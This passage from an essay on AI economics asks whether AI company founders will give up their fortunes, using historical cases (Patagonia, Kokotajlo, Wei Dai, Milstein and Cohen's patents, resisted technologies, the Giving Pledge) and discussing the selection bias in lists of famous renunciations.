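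Critics pointed out that the family still guides the trust, which gives it a good deal of influence, and that the gift had tax advantages. If the Chouinards had sold Patagonia, they might have owed around $700 million in tax. Instead they paid about $17.5 million on the gift to the trust and nothing on the rest. These savings fall far short of offsetting what they gave up, since a sale would have left them with roughly $2.3 billion after tax to spend as they liked. The Chouinards therefore gave up far more than Volvo did. They have already given the money away, though they kept much of the control.

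The Chouinards could do this because they owned the entire company and Patagonia needed no outside investors. Anthropic's founders own less than a tenth of Anthropic. They could still do with their own shares what Feeney did with his, or sign a binding contract with a charity now and deliver the shares when the sale restrictions end. Fear of losing control is no reason to wait, because the Class F share would keep its votes after the transfer.

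Some reasons for delay are more respectable. American law limits the tax deduction for gifts of stock to a fraction of the donor's income each year, so giving gradually can save a lot of tax. The founders may also want to see how AI affects the economy before choosing causes. But they could give irrevocably to a foundation and choose the causes later, and a contract could commit them to giving over many years. Keeping the pledge revocable mainly preserves their freedom not to give.

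### What two individuals risked or refused

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI forecasting the effects of AI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and told them in the exit papers that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he put at roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

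He met every test when he refused. He could have had the money by signing, it was his, he knew the amount, and he expected nothing in return for giving it up. Vox then reported on the exit papers in May. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, and the company released most former employees from the promise.

Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. If he still held it when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, it could have been worth close to $10 million, before accounting for dilution. By resigning, he gave up his salary and the equity he would have earned by staying. Refusing the agreement ultimately cost him nothing more, although he had no way of knowing that at the time. His refusal also freed other people to speak, which a quiet donation of $1.7 million would not have done.

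Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose proposal for digital money Nakamoto cited in the bitcoin paper, says he declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, at a valuation of about $1 billion. He thought another AI laboratory would increase the danger of a catastrophe, and he doubted that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. He also believed that Anthropic wanted investors known for their concern about AI safety because their investment would look like an endorsement.

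Anthropic's value has since multiplied about two thousand times. If later share issues diluted an early investor's stake by three-quarters, $100,000 invested in that round would be worth around $52 million. Dai could not have known this in 2021, when most start-ups with no product could be expected to fail. His refusal passes the tests of availability and ownership but only partly the test of knowledge. The evidence is his own word, though he mentioned the refusal publicly in 2023, long before most of the rise in Anthropic's value.

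Some of Dai's readers thought the sacrifice was pointless, since Anthropic could easily find the money elsewhere and he could have invested while stating his objections. Others replied that early investors and endorsements matter more than later ones, because they helped Anthropic recruit its first researchers, and that someone with a fortune in Anthropic stock would find it hard to argue for regulation that might lower its price. The second view seems right about 2021, when the company had little besides its reputation. But the shares went to another buyer, so his refusal raised no money for anyone else. If Dai would have invested $100,000 and given away the proceeds, refusing cost charity about $52 million.

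## What a list of famous cases can predict

People still discuss Daniel Kokotajlo's decision to risk $1.7 million and Wei Dai's decision to turn down an investment that could have made him rich. Hardly anyone mentions the thousands of others who accepted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is easy to mistake the refusals for typical behaviour.

The older cases have the same problem. People who use them to predict what AI developers will do usually reason roughly like this:

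1. Some creators of valuable technologies renounced large private gains.
2. Certain conditions, such as a professional rule against profiting, led them to do it.
3. Those conditions hold for AI developers, or they don't.
4. AI developers are therefore likely, or unlikely, to renounce their gains.

The insulin inventors, and probably the Curies, gave up a lot of money. But a forecast requires knowing how often creators do this, and these cases can't show whether it is one in three or one in a million. Finding the causes is harder still, because it requires comparing these people with others who faced the same conditions and kept the money. And what worked in a university in 1923 may not work in a company with thousands of times as much money at stake.

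### How lists exaggerate generosity

Suppose 1,000 inventors could each have made a fortune, and 10 of them renounced it. Journalists and historians cover 80% of the renouncers, because a sacrifice makes a good story, but only 5% of the rest. A list compiled from their work would contain 8 renouncers and about 50 others. Renouncers would make up about 14% of the list, although they are only 1% of the inventors. This is selection bias, which arises when a case's outcome affects its chance of being in the sample.

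Someone who knew both percentages could correct for the bias. A renouncer is 16 times as likely as another inventor to get on this list, so the true odds are a sixteenth of the odds on the list. In practice, nobody knows how much extra attention renouncers get. The same list would imply that about 4% of inventors renounced a fortune if renouncers were 4 times as likely to appear, and less than 0.2% if they were 100 times as likely.

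Articles about selfless inventors leave out everyone else, so they can't be used to calculate how often inventors renounce fortunes. They are also little help in identifying causes. Suppose 8 of 1,000 inventors renounced a fortune, and 6 of those 8 worked for universities. If 75% of the 1,000 worked for universities, university inventors were no more likely than the others to renounce a fortune. If only 20% did, they were 12 times as likely. A list of the 8 renouncers doesn't include that percentage, so it is little evidence that universities encourage generosity.

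### Why most inventors had no patent

Having no patent was normal for most of the nineteenth century, and the usual reason was secrecy.

*Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (Moser 2007) covers all 6,377 British and 550 American exhibits at the Crystal Palace Exhibition, the 1851 world's fair in London. Local committees had picked exhibits for their novelty and usefulness, with or without a patent, so the catalogues include inventions missing from patent records. The catalogue noted which British exhibits had patents, and Moser searched American patent records for the American exhibitors. Only 11% of British exhibits and 15% of American ones were patented. Her later version, *Innovation without Patents* (2012), covers more than 8,000 inventions from fairs up to 1915 and gives the same British figure.

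The rate varied enormously between industries, and more among the best inventions than among the rest.

| British exhibits, 1851 | Share with a patent | Share of prize-winners with a patent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing machinery | 30% | 47% |
| Engines | 25% | 39% |
| Agricultural machinery | 20% | 41% |
| Food processing | 8% | 10% |
| Textiles | 7% | 9% |
| Chemicals | 5% | 8% |
| Mining and metals | 5% | 5% |
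| All industries | 11% | 16% |

Moser's explanation is that machines were easier to copy than chemicals at the time. In 1850 Isaac Singer took 11 days to figure out how a rival's sewing machine worked. European dyers failed for centuries to copy a bright red from the Indus Valley that took 30 secret steps, including one with rancid oil and sheep dung. A dye-maker who patented a dye would have had to publish the recipe.

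She tested this with the periodic table, which appeared in 1869 and made it much easier to find out what a competitor's chemical contained. The share of American chemical exhibits with a patent rose from zero in 1851 to 16% in 1893 and 18% in 1915. Generosity is a poor explanation for this, since chemists would have had to become less generous just as their rivals learned to analyse their products. Cost doesn't explain much either. A British patent cost up to $37,000 in year-2000 dollars and an American one $618, but inventors in both countries patented in the same industries.

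Moser inferred the role of secrecy from these patterns, and a few exhibitors may well have been generous. Inventors with valuable secrets may also have stayed away from the fair, which would make the true share of inventions with patents even lower. Her figures still show how easily a list could go wrong. If 890 of the 1,000 imaginary inventors had no patent, and admirers mistook 1% of the ordinary ones in that group for benefactors, the list would include about 9 false renouncers alongside the 10 real ones. AI companies that keep their weights secret are in much the same position as the dye-makers, so their lack of interest in patents isn't evidence of generosity.

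### How often there is a fortune to refuse

Very few inventions earn enough that giving them away would be a large sacrifice. Stanford University handled about 10,000 inventions between 1970 and 2014, and only 77 earned more than $1 million. The licensing office's *OTL overview* lists three as big winners, which together brought in $1.08 billion, nearly two thirds of the total.

Suppose 1% of inventors would renounce a gain of that size if they had the chance. There would be one renunciation for every 100 big winners, and at Stanford's rate, 100 big winners would require about 330,000 inventions. So the lack of a well-documented case of an inventor giving up a billion dollars is weak evidence about how inventors behave, because hardly any have had the opportunity.

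Company founders have had the chance to give up a fortune much more often. The world has more than 3,000 billionaires, many of whom built the companies that made them rich. People like Chuck Feeney, who gave away nearly everything, are famous because they are so rare. Anthropic's founders resemble these company founders more than they resemble salaried scientists.

### Monoclonal antibodies and recombinant DNA

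Even without a full count, comparing two similar inventions that turned out differently can help identify causes. Two methods from the 1970s make a good pair because both came out of publicly funded biology, both transformed medicine, and their inventors published them within two years of each other. One went unpatented in Britain, while the other earned $255 million in the United States.

An antibody is a protein that sticks to one particular target, such as part of a virus. Animals make millions of kinds at once, but before 1975 nobody could produce a single chosen kind indefinitely. César Milstein and Georges Köhler, at the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, injected a mouse with a target substance, took antibody-making cells from its spleen and fused them with cancer cells, which keep dividing. Each fused cell grew into a colony that made one antibody, called a monoclonal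 antibody. They ended their paper, published in August 1975, by predicting medical and industrial uses.

Milstein tried to have the method patented. In *Goose that lost the golden egg* (2000), he recalls that he sent off the paper for this purpose before publication, "but nothing happened." Only the National Research Development Corporation (NRDC), a government body separate from the MRC, could apply for the patent, and neither the inventors nor their laboratory could expect any of the money. The NRDC replied that it could not "identify any immediate practical applications", according to Marks in *Overlooked scientific innovation reaps rewards 40 years on*.

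Milstein also sent cells to other scientists. Hilary Koprowski's team at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia built on them and in 1979 and 1980 received the first patents on monoclonal antibodies, as Marks recounts. Margaret Thatcher, the new prime minister, treated the lost patent as a national failure. Asked years later whether he was unhappy about it, Milstein said that he had not been, but that Thatcher had.

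The other method, recombinant DNA, joins pieces of DNA from different sources and copies them inside bacteria. Genentech later used it to make human insulin. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published the method in November 1973. Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, learned of the work six months later from a newspaper article and phoned Cohen. According to Reimers (1998), in the oral history *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents*, Cohen agreed that the work was important but said "no patents".

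Reimers changed Cohen's mind by arguing that drug companies would not pay to develop a medicine without some protection from copiers, and that a licence could require them to follow safety rules. The rules mattered because many scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape. Reimers then needed the consent of the University of California and of three organisations that had funded the research. He filed the application one week before the American deadline, when it was already too late to apply anywhere else.

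The patent office took six years to approve the first patent. Stanford refused to give Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, an exclusive licence and instead licensed any company that applied, at first for only 0.5% of sales of finished products. One Stanford graduate wrote to complain that the university was charging too little. Reimers had practical reasons for the low rate, since the patent covered only the United States and might not have survived a lawsuit.

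The safety argument for the patent had little practical effect. The National Institutes of Health did not want to police companies, so Reimers softened the clause to a request that they try to follow the rules. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, finds little evidence that the patent made the research safer, and notes that UCSF scientists broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene.

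The two scientists' first reactions would have suggested the opposite results. Milstein submitted his method for patenting and earned nothing from it, while Cohen objected to a patent and his method earned $255 million. Attitudes to patenting were otherwise similar in the two cases. Marks writes that Milstein found patents slightly distasteful, and many of Cohen's colleagues objected to his patent, including the Nobel laureate Paul Berg, who complained to Reimers in person. An anonymous expert who reviewed the application predicted considerable royalties but thought it ignored other scientists' contributions and would reflect badly on the university's ideals of public service.

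The rules and incentives around the two men explain the results better. Stanford could keep most of what it earned, and it employed Reimers to find inventions worth licensing. Before he arrived, it had left licensing to an outside agency and received about $4,500 in fourteen years. The American one-year grace period also helped, because under British rules Stanford would have lost its chance to patent before Reimers read the newspaper. The NRDC could also have used the grace period, but Milstein says that a year later it still saw nothing to patent.

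Later events at the same Cambridge laboratory, involving the same kind of molecule, support this explanation. By the mid-1980s the MRC had won the right to patent its own inventions, and it went on to license improved antibodies to more than 40 companies, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *History of technology transfer*. By 2015 the MRC had earned over £486 million from such patents. Some of the scientists also received shares in a company that sold for about £700 million. But attitudes had also changed by then, and Milstein worried that young scientists had become too interested in business.

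How much Britain lost is less clear. Marks reports that royalties on the original method would probably have been negligible, because mouse antibodies needed a lot of refinement to become good drugs. An American patent granted in 1979 would have expired in 1996, before most of the best-selling antibody drugs reached patients. "Negligible" may be too strong, since companies were selling antibody-based tests in the 1980s. But the Cambridge laboratory thinks the lack of a patent may have helped the field by leaving others free to improve the method.

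In 1982, Cohen would have belonged on a list of renouncers. He had waived his personal share of the royalties, partly because colleagues were criticising him, and Reimers believes the money went to the University of Pennsylvania, where Cohen had trained. In about 1983 or 1984, a few years after the first licences, Cohen decided to take his share himself, though he pointed out that he might still be donating it. The patent ran until 1997. Reimers had heard that Boyer gave his share to UCSF, but Boyer had already "made a ton of money through Genentech."

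Comparing Cambridge with Stanford cannot separate the effects of the law, the licensing office and the inventors' incentives, because all three differed. Insulin and thyroxine make another pair, as do the Web and Gopher, but three pairs are still very few. They do give some reason to look at who receives the money before looking at anyone's character. At AI companies, the people involved stand to profit even more than at Stanford, because founders, employees and investors all hold shares.

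### Technologies that people decided not to build

The research group AI Impacts has collected a different set of precedents. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of "concerns about downsides that wouldn't directly affect that actor." A company that abandons a product because it might hurt strangers would count, but one that does so for fear of lawsuits would not.

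The group has investigated three cases in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what each of them cost.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who stopped or slowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
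| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Voters, politicians and regulators |
| Challenge trials of Covid vaccines, which infect volunteers on purpose | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Research ethics boards |

The page also lists about a dozen possible cases that the group has not studied, including human genetic engineering and airships.

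AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from the three cases. Social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Scientists have the most influence while a field is young and small. Few published on geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers then grew more than twentyfold within two years. Accidents and scandals also matter for decades, and opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima.

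The essay acknowledges its main weakness, which is the appropriability problem again, since nobody knows who would have collected the money. The temptation in these cases might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. For example, a vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. The people who refused were also often not the ones who would have profited. An ethics board that blocks a trial gives up nothing of its own, so it fails the ownership test.

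The collection also has a selection problem. The researchers brainstorm and ask colleagues for examples of technologies that people resisted. Without a matching list of technologies that people built despite similar objections, they can describe how resistance worked but not how often it succeeds.

Declining to build something is also different from declining to profit from it. Italy's ban on nuclear power meant that nobody in Italy got the electricity, whereas patients still got insulin, and paid less for it, when its inventors gave up their royalties. An AI company could cancel a dangerous model and keep all the profits from its safer ones, or it could release every model it builds and give the profits away.

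The pressures differ too. A company that built a reactor without permission would lose its reputation and probably its business, because doing so is illegal and the public opposes it. A founder who keeps the profits of a successful company is acting legally and as people expect. AI developers have no equivalent of the Toronto doctors' rule. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would even stop dangerous AI research now, because so many people have already built careers in the field. A taboo on AI fortunes would face the same resistance from shareholders.

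### Is AI too different from everything before it?

Perhaps none of these cases matters, because nothing in history resembles AGI. The amounts would be far larger than in any of these cases. A company earning a windfall might also be powerful enough to ignore the courts meant to enforce its promises, which was never true of Volvo or the University of Toronto. AI Impacts adds that developers can probably capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of geoengineering, so the temptation should be stronger.

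The reply is that the people and the legal arrangements are familiar. AI founders care about money, reputation and beating their rivals, as earlier founders did. Their companies issue shares, owe duties to shareholders and need investors' consent to change the terms. OpenAI's profit caps ended for reasons that were not peculiar to AI, and someone who knew only the history of ordinary start-ups could have predicted that investors and staff would push against them.

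This reply works well as long as AI companies depend on other people. OpenAI's staff could force Altman's return in 2023 because the company could not do its research without them. If AI systems did most of the research, the staff would lose this power, and a company that paid for its own computers could ignore investors as well. Its leaders would then be freer to either give the money away or keep it. The precedents are weak evidence of what such leaders would do, because they come from people who needed the cooperation of others.

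The size of the fortunes could also make generosity easier. Kokotajlo would have felt the loss of his OpenAI equity. An Anthropic founder who gives away 80% will still have billions of dollars and can live as comfortably as an ordinary rich person. Yet many billionaires don't keep their promises to give, which suggests that comfort isn't the main obstacle.

Of the 22 American signatories of the Giving Pledge who had died, only 8 appear to have kept it. This record is a better basis for a forecast than any list of famous renunciations, because it includes every American who signed and later died, whether or not they kept their word. But the sample is small, and the true rate of keeping the pledge could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The figure also applies only to people who have made a promise, and most owners of AI companies have not.
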